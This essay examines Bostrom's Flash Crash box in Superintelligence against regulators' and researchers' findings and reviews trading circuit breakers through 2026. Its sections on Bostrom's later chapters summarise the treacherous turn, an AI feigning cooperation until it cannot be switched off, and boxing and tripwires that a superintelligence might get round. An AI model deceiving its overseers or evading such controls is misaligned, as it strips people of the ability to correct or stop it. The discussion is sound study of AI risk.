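# The 2010 Flash Crash as a cautionary tale in Bostrom's Superintelligence

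## What does Bostrom say about the Flash Crash, and why is it in his book?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices on the US stock and futures markets fell steeply within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. At the low point, about a trillion dollars of market value had been lost. Automated trading programs were on both sides of most of the trades in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) retold the episode in Box 2, near the start of *Superintelligence*, his book about machines far more intelligent than people. He drew three lessons from it but warned that it was not an example of the danger the book is about.

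### Some market terms

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. If the contract is on a share index, a number that tracks the prices of many companies' shares, the two sides settle the difference in cash. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trades electronically in Chicago. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $52,000 to $60,000 in May 2010. Someone who has bought E-Minis and not yet sold them holds a "long position", which gains when the index rises and loses when it falls.

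The exchange keeps an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Suppose buyers are waiting for 500 contracts each at prices of 1,100, 1,099 and 1,098. Somebody who sells 400 contracts gets 1,100 for all of them. Somebody who sells 1,500 at once fills all three sets of orders, and the next seller has to take less than 1,098. The market in this example has little liquidity, which is the amount a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far.

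Trading volume is the number of contracts or shares that change hands in a period. Volume and liquidity often rise together, because a busy market tends to have many orders waiting, but volume can also rise without liquidity. If ten firms pass the same 100 contracts once around a circle, volume rises by 1,000 contracts, but the order book is no deeper than before and nobody outside the circle has bought anything.

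High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold only small positions. Fundamental traders are investors, such as pension funds, that want to build up or reduce a position rather than resell within minutes. The difference matters in a falling market because a high-frequency trader that buys from a worried seller will be selling again almost at once. A circuit breaker is a rule, usually automatic, that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast.

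### Where Box 2 stands in the book

Chapter 1 of *Superintelligence* covers the history of AI and what AI could do by 2014. Bostrom goes through game-playing programs, hearing aids, route-finders, speech recognition, spam filters and military logistics software. He says essentially all of these are narrow, meaning good at one kind of task and useless outside it. Then he turns to finance, which he calls a "high-stakes and extremely competitive environment" where AI systems already operate.

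Bostrom distinguishes trading programs that only carry out a fund manager's order to buy or sell from programs that adapt their strategy to the market. The program at the centre of his crash story is of the first, simpler kind. Other systems he describes scan news feeds for keywords or look for small price gaps between markets. He cites figures from the research firm TABB Group showing that high-frequency traders accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets. The passage ends by referring readers to Box 2, and after the box the chapter moves on to what experts expect from AI in future.

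The box is an illustration in a survey of existing technology, and no later step in the argument depends on it. The first edition's index lists the Flash Crash only on these pages. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 summary of the book's first eighteen pages for an online discussion, lists the financial market as one of eight uses of AI but leaves out the crash. Bostrom kept the text of the box in the 2016 paperback, apart from a few corrected typos.

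In Bostrom's account, US shares were already down 4% that day on worries about European debt when a mutual fund company started a program, the sell algorithm, to sell a large number of E-Minis at a rate tied to a measure of liquidity. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and, with few fundamental traders buying, sold them on to one another like a "hot potato". The sell algorithm treated the resulting rise in volume as a sign of high liquidity and sold faster, which pushed prices down further, and at some point the high-frequency traders began to withdraw. Then Stop Logic, the Chicago exchange's circuit breaker, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and soon began to recover. Some individual shares had meanwhile traded at one cent or at $100,000, and after the close the exchanges and regulators decided to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from their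 level before the crisis.

For this account Bostrom cites the findings of the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US securities and futures. In the same endnote he cites *What Happened on May 6th?*, by CME Group, the company that runs the Chicago exchange, for "a different perspective", but he does not explain there how the two differ. The company's paper cannot be a reply to the regulators' findings, because it is dated 10 May 2010, four days after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a page that lists the official documents, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full joint report to 30 September.

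### The three lessons

Bostrom's first lesson in the box is that simple components, such as the sell algorithm and the high-frequency traders' programs, can interact to produce complicated effects that nobody expected. He adds that systemic risk, a danger that lies in the whole system rather than in any one part, can build up as new elements are introduced. People may not see it until something goes wrong, "and sometimes not even then". In an endnote he asks readers not to take this as an argument against high-frequency trading, which might normally do good by adding liquidity and making markets more efficient.

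Bostrom's second lesson is that capable professionals can give a program an instruction based on a sensible and normally sound assumption, here that trading volume is a good measure of liquidity. The program then keeps acting on it with "iron-clad logical consistency" when the assumption is no longer true. In the circle of ten firms, a program that sells faster as volume rises would speed up because of the 1,000 contracts, although no new buyer had appeared. On this account, the program had no bug. The trouble came from a difference between the instruction's wording and its purpose, which does no harm on an ordinary day. Bostrom adds that the algorithm does not care about human dismay at the result unless it is "a very special kind of algorithm".

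Bostrom's remaining lesson is that automation helped to end the crash as well as to cause it. The exchange had installed a halt that ran automatically, because its designers had correctly foreseen that the triggering events could come too fast for people to respond. Bostrom concludes that safety functions need to be in place in advance and execute automatically, rather than depend on human supervision while the system is running. This lesson combines a claim about what stopped the fall in prices on 6 May with a principle for designing fast systems. The principle could be sound even if the halt deserved less credit than he gives it.

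### The disclaimer

Bostrom places a warning between the story and its lessons, and anyone who cites Box 2 should include it. He calls the retelling a "digression" because the trading software was fairly crude and had little intelligence, and because the danger it posed is "fundamentally different" from the one superintelligence would pose.

Bostrom tentatively defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is smart only at chess. A program that reads a volume figure and adjusts its rate of selling falls far short of the definition.

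Bostrom does not explain the fundamental difference in the box, but it is clear enough from chapter 8. There he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to get away with it. He also distinguishes "malignant" failures, which involve an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A malignant failure leaves no opportunity to try again. It also requires a great deal of prior success, since only a very capable system could do that much damage.

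No program in Bostrom's account of the Flash Crash makes a plan, hides an intention or resists the trading halt, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the close. It would therefore be a misreading to present Box 2 as his evidence that AI could destroy humanity. The lessons are compatible with the disclaimer because they concern how parts interact, how people word instructions and when they install safeguards, none of which requires the machine to be intelligent.

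### What the later chapters add

Bostrom writes that the theme of a program that keeps following its instructions will come up again, but he doesn't say where. The closest match is "perverse instantiation" in chapter 8, where a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. He gives a series of examples in which each new instruction is meant to fix the last. An AI told to make us smile paralyses human facial muscles into constant smiles. If it is forbidden to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If its goal is instead to make us happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

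Bostrom grants that a superintelligent machine may well understand that nobody meant this. But its goal is the one in the code, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only as a means, for example as something to imitate until it is too strong for them to switch off. This is the main point that chapter 8 adds to the box. In his telling, the sell algorithm went wrong because it had no way of registering that circumstances had changed. In perverse instantiation, the failure comes from competence, since a better search for ways to meet the goal finds ones the programmers never considered. Better information about liquidity might have prevented the sell algorithm's mistake, but more information would not help a system whose goal is wrong.

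Bostrom returns to the "very special kind of algorithm" in chapter 10, where he discusses the "genie", an AI that carries out commands one at a time. He argues that it ought to obey the intention behind a command rather than its literal meaning. Much of the rest of the book is about how to build such an AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already raised the worry in 1960. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in an endnote to chapter 1, Wiener wrote that people who use a machine too fast to interfere with had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Wiener's sentence combines the concerns about faulty instructions and about speed that rules out correction, which Box 2 treats separately.

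Safety functions installed in advance return in chapter 9, on the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Bostrom insists there that some method of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it will be too late. One family of methods, capability control, limits what the system can do. Its members are:

- boxing, which confines the system and restricts its channels to the outside world;
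- incentives, which arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays;
- stunting, which limits its faculties or its information;
- tripwires, which test it, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity.

Of the safeguards Bostrom describes, tripwires are the most like circuit breakers. Some monitor the AI's behaviour. For example, a fake internet connection can trigger a shutdown if the AI tries to use it. Others monitor the AI's internal processes, for example by detecting changes in how it represents its final goals. A third type tests the AI's ability at frequent intervals and pauses or slows it if it is improving unexpectedly fast, much as a circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too quickly.

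Bostrom is much less confident in Chapter 9 than in the box, though. He recommends tripwires as an extra precaution while a system is under development, but doubts they could hold a full superintelligence, which might find ways around any tripwire people can devise. Stop Logic doesn't face this problem, because a falling market doesn't look for ways around it. *Superintelligence 13*, a later post from the same reading group, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, which leaves room for someone less careful to build an unrestrained one. The post compares these methods to slowing down AI research, which is also useful while people look for something better.

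Bostrom adds in Chapter 9 that a tripwire's value depends on what people do after it goes off, a condition missing from the box on the Flash Crash. If impatient managers simply switch the system back on, he writes, they have gained no safety even if the tripwire worked as intended. In his account of 6 May, however, trading resumed after five seconds, and the resumption was the success. A pause can be enough for a market because traders may use the time to reconsider, but it doesn't make a machine safer if its goals are the same when it restarts.

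Bostrom already raises some doubts about automatic halts in an endnote to chapter 1. He mentions a smaller market scare on 1 August 2012, which he attributes partly to a circuit breaker that did not also respond to extreme changes in the number of shares traded. He takes this to foreshadow another theme, the difficulty of anticipating all the ways a plausible-seeming rule might go wrong. The endnote combines two of his lessons, since a circuit breaker is itself a program following an instruction, and its designers also had to make assumptions about what trouble would look like.

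Bostrom does not say he will return to the lesson about simple parts and hidden systemic risk, probably because the book is mainly concerned with a single system that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The Flash Crash had no such system. In his account, it came from many limited programs trading with one another, with none in charge.

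## What happened on 6 May 2010, and has the official explanation held up?

In the joint report, the regulators' staffs blamed a very large automated sale in a market that was already short of buyers. Later studies of the trading records have mostly supported that explanation, though they allow for other contributing causes and contradict part of Bostrom's retelling.

### The fall in futures prices

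*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the joint report's account at length. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. If share prices fell, its gain on the futures would offset part of the loss on the shares it owned. The company set the program to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next.

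By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, fundamental traders and arbitrageurs bought them. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between markets for nearly the same thing. They bought E-Minis in Chicago while selling SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index, or the shares of the companies in it. Their trades absorbed some of the selling in the futures market but moved it to the stock market.

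The worst moment came just before the trading pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, according to the joint report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Buy orders in the order book fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

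### The second crisis, in single shares

Many individual shares hit their lows after the E-Mini had begun to recover, because buyers had pulled back from the stock market and sell orders kept arriving. Many of these were stop-loss orders from small investors, which are instructions to sell automatically if a price drops to a set level. With few genuine buyers left, some sales went through at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers post without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

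Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

### How selling could feed on itself

Waddell & Reed had sold 75,000 E-Minis in a single day once before, within the previous year. That sale took over five hours, at under 250 contracts a minute, and the company used a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On 6 May the sell algorithm sold about 2,700 contracts a minute on average in its first 13 minutes. The regulators' staffs wrote in their joint report that the algorithm responded to rising volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold.

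A simplified calculation shows when such a loop would get out of hand. Suppose other people's trading comes to a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, and the program always manages to sell exactly 9% of the previous minute's volume. Suppose also that each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then:

volume this minute = 20,000 + 0.09 × *m* × volume in the previous minute

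If *m* is 5, the program sells 1,800 contracts in its first minute, which add 9,000 to the starting volume of 20,000. Next it sells 9% of 29,000, or 2,610, which add 13,050 to the starting volume. The increases get smaller, and volume settles at about 36,400, or 1.8 times its starting level. If the first buyer keeps each contract, so that *m* is 1, volume rises by only a tenth. Volume keeps growing only if 0.09 × *m* is more than 1, so each contract would have to change hands more than 11 times a minute.

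The joint report's figures don't show what *m* was. High-frequency traders were passing contracts around very fast in the last 15 seconds, but those contracts came from every seller in the market, not only from the sell algorithm. The calculation also leaves out prices, and a falling price can set off more selling by traders unconnected to the program. Still, the calculation suggests that the sell algorithm's own sales could have sped it up considerably without a runaway loop.

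The day after the joint report, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the program accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply. A program that aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume will fall behind when volume is rising quickly. If volume grows to 1.8 times its earlier level in a minute, 9% of the old volume is only 5% of the new. So the program may have been selling faster and still falling short of 9%. If it was instead failing to sell as much as it aimed to, the loop was weaker than in the calculation, and at a 5% share each contract would have had to change hands more than 20 times a minute.

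CME Group also pointed out that the program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, so the program must have sold the last 40,000 contracts in about seven, roughly twice the earlier rate. The market recovered despite this, so fast selling alone can't explain the fall, and the shortage of buyers before 2:45 must have mattered a great deal.

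### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues looked for that shortage in the records of every regular E-Mini trade in the day sessions of 3 to 6 May, which covered over 15,000 accounts. They first identified the intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day without building up a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, and its position had to stay very small relative to its trading, both during the day and at the close. They labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They used only the earlier days to classify accounts, so unusual trading on 6 May could not remove a firm from its group.

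The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Waddell & Reed was trying to sell 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, fundamental traders as a whole sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Another group, which probably included many arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. These numbers fit the official explanation well, because the intermediaries could pass contracts along but would not keep many of them.

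The study also found that the 16 accounts did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. On the earlier days, prices tended to rise in the second after these traders had bought more than they sold. They were often quick enough to buy the last contracts on offer at one price just before the price rose. The statistical link between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning that they accepted whatever price waiting buyers offered, while prices fell further. The slower Market Makers did change their pattern, but they kept what they had bought until after the pause.

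The finding that high-frequency traders' behavior "did not change" does not fully clear them. Selling quickly does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but it may do a lot when buy orders for only 1,050 contracts are left. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim cause and effect in either direction, since prices and holdings influence each other. Their study is also not a fully independent check, because the regulators based part of their account of the futures market on an early version of it, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

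### Was the sale too small, or too passive?

CME Group disputed that the sale was unusual. It described the orders as a legitimate hedge, entered in small quantities, and noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But trading volume is a poor measure of liquidity, and the sell algorithm went wrong by relying on it. The sale was more than 12 times the 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold, and it produced the largest one-day change in any E-Mini trader's position that year.

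The exchange company CME Group (2015) later went further, stating that it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, in which the triggering event was a sale of futures.

Nanex, a market data company, objected on more technical grounds that the sell algorithm posted only passive orders, which wait in the order book until a buyer accepts them. An aggressive seller pushes the price down by using up the waiting buy orders, but passive orders don't do this. The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which name a minimum price, and half were market orders, which take the best price available. If they are right, Nanex's objection fails for at least half of the orders.

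In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that arbitrage between markets broke down. Their explanation adds to the official one more than it replaces it. Normally an arbitrageur who buys E-Minis and sells SPY connects a large seller in Chicago with buyers in New York. When arbitrageurs stop, "a large seller only meets local buyers", as Menkveld puts it in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*. The evidence is that prices for the same thing in different places diverged unusually far. The two researchers add in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

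Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY failed at about 2:44:27, a minute before the low. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper entitled *The Flash Crash*, date the start of the abrupt fall to about 2:42, so the failure of arbitrage can't have started the fall, but it may well have made the last minute worse. Faulty data links between the two cities are unlikely to have caused that failure, because Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about eight thousandths of a second, right up to the pause.

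### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities accused a London futures trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 E-Minis at each of four price levels, a few steps above the current price. The 2,400 contracts made it look as if a lot of selling was coming, but the orders were too far from the current price for anyone to accept them. An expert for the government, Terry Hendershott, argued that such imbalances between sell and buy orders affect later prices.

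Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement. The plea leaves little doubt that he was spoofing, but it doesn't show that he caused the crash, because spoofing is a crime whether or not prices collapse.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the connection with prices using the full E-Mini order book, ten price levels deep on each side and recorded to the millisecond. Kirilenko and colleagues had seen only completed trades. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by an unusual margin at the deeper levels where Sarao placed his orders. But similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

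The researchers then measured how an imbalance in one five-second period affected prices in the next, using 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at Sarao's usual levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The fall before the pause was about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large. Even this small effect was statistically significant only when they included 6 May in the sample. A different statistical model, which followed prices for about two minutes, also gave very small effects.

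They conclude that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Their argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because most of the 34 days were fairly ordinary and a market that is running out of buyers may react more strongly than an average one. They also concede that nobody can now rule out an indirect effect, in which other programs watched the deep levels of the order book and slower traders left because of what those programs did.

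Aldrich and colleagues find the official explanation consistent with their data. They also built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third trader who stands for everyone else. In it, a crash can happen without any news or spoofing, and becomes more likely as fast traders who use up liquidity come to outnumber fundamental ones. The simulation shows that the crash could have happened as the official explanation describes, but not that it did. Aldrich and colleagues were also the first to notice that published reports of SPY trades began to arrive increasingly late at about the time the crash started. Traders may have pulled out because the prices they saw were stale, or the reports may have been late only because trading was so hectic. Aldrich and colleagues had not settled which when they wrote.

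### Box 2 against the evidence

Bostrom's feedback loop is well supported as a description of what the sell algorithm was built to do. How much the loop contributed to the crash is much less certain, because other sellers made over 95% of the sales in the steepest minutes. Bostrom also writes that the program interpreted volume as a sign of liquidity, which obscures a human choice. The program only applied the 9% rule. The same company had earlier used methods that took account of price and time, and someone decided not to use them on a day when traders were already nervous.

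His claim that high-frequency traders "started withdrawing from the market" before the pause does not fit the E-Mini, the market he is describing. The 16 accounts' share of trading did fall, from 34% on the previous three days to 29% on 6 May. But total volume more than doubled, so they traded many more contracts than usual, and high-frequency traders accounted for about half of trading in the last 15 seconds before the pause. They may have cancelled some of their waiting buy orders, which records of completed trades would not show. The claim fits the stock market better. According to the joint report, some high-frequency firms there cut back or stopped trading while individual shares were collapsing, by which time the E-Mini was already recovering.

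Bostrom's figure of a trillion dollars is reasonable as a rounded total for the day's losses at the low point, but too high for the few minutes of the crash itself. He gives no separate source for the number, which was common in the press. *Rise of the Trader-Bots* (2015), a magazine column, puts the loss at a trillion "in a matter of minutes", while Aldrich and colleagues write of "hundreds of billions". All US shares together were worth roughly $14 trillion that spring, so the sudden drop of 5% to 6% comes to between $700 billion and $840 billion. At the low point, the main indices were down 9% to 10% on the day, which comes to about $1.3 trillion.

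## Do automatic trading halts work as well as Bostrom's third lesson suggests?

Bostrom's lesson that safety functions should be in place in advance and run automatically draws on a single five-second trading pause. The pause probably helped reverse the fall in E-Mini prices, though how much is uncertain, and it did not stop individual shares from collapsing. Since 2010, some halts seem to have steadied a market, but at least one made the selling worse.

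### How Stop Logic works

When there are few buyers, stop-loss orders can trigger one another, because each sale pushes the price down to the level that sets off the next. Stop Logic interrupts this chain by pausing trading for a few seconds. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?*, it acts if stop orders would cause trades outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was 6 index points, or about 0.6% at the day's low of 1,056. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then matches the waiting orders at a single price, as in an auction, and ordinary trading resumes.

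Stop Logic pauses trading when stop orders are about to cause a price jump, regardless of how far the price has already fallen. The E-Mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes when Stop Logic paused trading at 2:45:28. The exchange also automatically rejected any single order for more than 2,000 contracts and any sell order priced more than 12 points below the last trade. A program that sold 75,000 contracts in small orders could comply with both limits.

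### Did the pause end the crash?

In the joint report, the regulators' staffs credited the pause with helping prices to recover. CME Group did too, and put the E-Mini's low at exactly the moment the pause began. The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Very few buy orders were left, and the five-second pause let new ones build up without sellers filling them. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything, so many of the new orders probably came from programs. The sell algorithm kept selling afterwards, so the recovery depended on new buyers.

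Aldrich and colleagues found a complication in the timing. In their data, prices kept falling when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and turned clearly upward only about 15 seconds later. A data-feed fault had been delaying reports of SPY trades since 2:42:45, and those delays paused at about the moment prices turned.

The fault affected trades made away from the exchanges, for example inside a broker's own system. These made up 18% of SPY's volume that day. Firms had 90 seconds to report them to a public feed, which mixed them with trades from the exchanges. As some reports came in later and later, the feed jumped between current prices and older, higher ones. On 6 May there were 878 quarter-second intervals in which the reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days in the sample had more than one.

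Aldrich and colleagues suggest that if the confusing prices had driven buyers away, the pause may have helped only by accident, because it briefly stopped the firms whose reports were late. They also allow that the pause was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

Another proposed cause of the recovery is that firms began to label the late trades as late. But this happened only at 2:46:18, about half a minute after prices had turned, so it can't have started the recovery. The break in the late reports fits the timing better, but there is no public record of which feeds the traders' programs used. The trading pause is still the simplest explanation, because prices turned within seconds of it. But one episode can't show what prices would have done without the pause, and Bostrom doesn't mention this doubt.

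### Why single shares kept falling

Stop Logic covered only futures in Chicago. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trading in a share, and used it on the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52. Other trading venues didn't have to slow trading too, so orders went to them, where there were possibly fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble hit its low 83 seconds after the slowdown began. The exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but the shares still fell to one cent on other venues. CME Group, which pointed this out, had a reason to blame the stock exchanges, but the times support its account.

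The stock market already had market-wide circuit breakers, which applied when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. On 6 May it fell by about 9%, but even a slightly larger fall would not have stopped trading. The 10% trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m., according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), and the sell algorithm started at 2:32. By then only a 20% fall would have halted trading, and the market would have stayed closed for the rest of the day.

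### How the rules changed

From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to a presentation by Moise (2023), the system halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes after mistaken trades, and reopening auctions worked poorly. Cui and Gozluklu (2016) found in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* that the halts also had side effects on shares that were still trading.

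In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with "limit up, limit down" price bands, which the SEC made permanent in 2019. The bands are set around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies they are 5% above and below that average, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the offer. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule a share trading near $40, as Accenture was, can't suddenly sell for one cent.

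According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025. About 11% of these cases ended in a pause. There were 10,763 pauses, up from 8,787 in 2024.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extends price bands to overnight trading, with a planned start on 6 December 2026. The overnight bands are wider, generally 20% either side. The price limits are automatic, but reaching one does not automatically pause trading. People at the exchange that lists the share can choose to halt it for the rest of the night, so that trading resumes when there are more buyers and sellers.

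The SEC also approved new thresholds for market-wide halts in 2012. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% at any time. Under these rules, the Flash Crash would have caused a 15-minute halt.

### How halts have done since

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and the new price bands caused 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds like SPY, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they can't do this well if trading in the fund keeps stopping or if they don't know what the holdings are worth. That morning, other safeguards kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading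 at the open on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The safeguards can't explain everything, since a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly although all of those shares had opened on time.

The market-wide thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

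| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days the index fell further after the halt, but investors were reacting to bad news that was still there 15 minutes later, so the falls don't mean that the halts failed. The Working Group, made up of the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices soon became steadier after reopening. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the same four halts, is also favourable on balance. It finds that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened,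 but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

South Korea has had far more halts in 2026. Its exchange has a circuit breaker that stops trading for 20 minutes when the Kospi, the main share index, falls 8%. A halt in late June was the fifth of the year and only the eleventh ever on the Kospi, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). By 6 November the exchange had used a circuit breaker ten times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The results varied even within a week. MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) reported that shares ended 12% down on 4 March despite a halt. On 9 March, however, the index recovered some of its loss and closed 6% down, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes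 at 1,100* (2026).

### The magnet effect

Expecting a halt can also change how people trade. Suppose a fund plans to sell 60,000 shares over the next hour, or 1,000 a minute. If it expects a halt in ten minutes, it has to sell 6,000 a minute to finish before then. When many investors do this, prices fall faster and the halt comes sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derived the effect from a mathematical model in which investors know that a halt may be coming. Volatility, trading activity and the risk of a large drop all rise sharply as the price nears the trigger. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices. These results don't depend on panic or foolishness, because an investor who has borrowed to buy shares can normally sell some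 as prices fall, but not during a halt, so it makes sense to sell beforehand. The researchers report that market data support the model's predictions.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a clear case of trading halts failing. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. It closed the market early on its first day, Monday 4 January. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reported that on the Thursday trading paused at 9:42 a.m. and ended for the day at around 10:00. The fall from 5% to 7% therefore took only a few minutes of trading. That evening the regulator suspended the rule and said that it had amplified volatility. The thresholds were very low for such a volatile market, and would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to *Weekly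 Review 1/2016* (2016) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

Researchers still disagree about the Chinese case. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made it slower to settle on new prices. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Neither result can be very secure, because there were only two days of halts to study.

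The Working Group found no magnet effect in the US in 2020 either. It noted that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching the 7% trigger, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the 13% trigger. This shows that prices can approach a trigger without hitting it, but it is weak evidence about the magnet effect, which concerns how fast prices fall near a trigger. On 16 March the index hit the 7% trigger one second after the market opened, so traders had almost no time to rush to sell before the halt.

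### When a halt helps

A trading halt needs a measurable trigger that keeps representing an equally severe fall. The first US market-wide circuit breakers, from 1988, applied when the Dow fell by 250 and 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 the first trigger was a fall of only 4.5%, even though the exchanges had raised it to 350 points. The market hit that trigger, fell again after reopening and closed early with a loss of about 7%. The exchanges switched to percentage triggers the next year.

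It also matters whether one operator can stop all the relevant trading. In March 2020 CME Group halted its index futures by hand, after a conference call with the stock exchanges. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the delays. That did little harm in a 15-minute halt, but a minute would have been far too long on 6 May 2010. A halt in only one place can also backfire. When the pound crashed in October 2016, pauses on CME Group's exchange may have made the fall worse, according to Bank of England findings reported in The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. Most trading in pounds takes place elsewhere, so the pauses removed one source of prices without stopping the selling.

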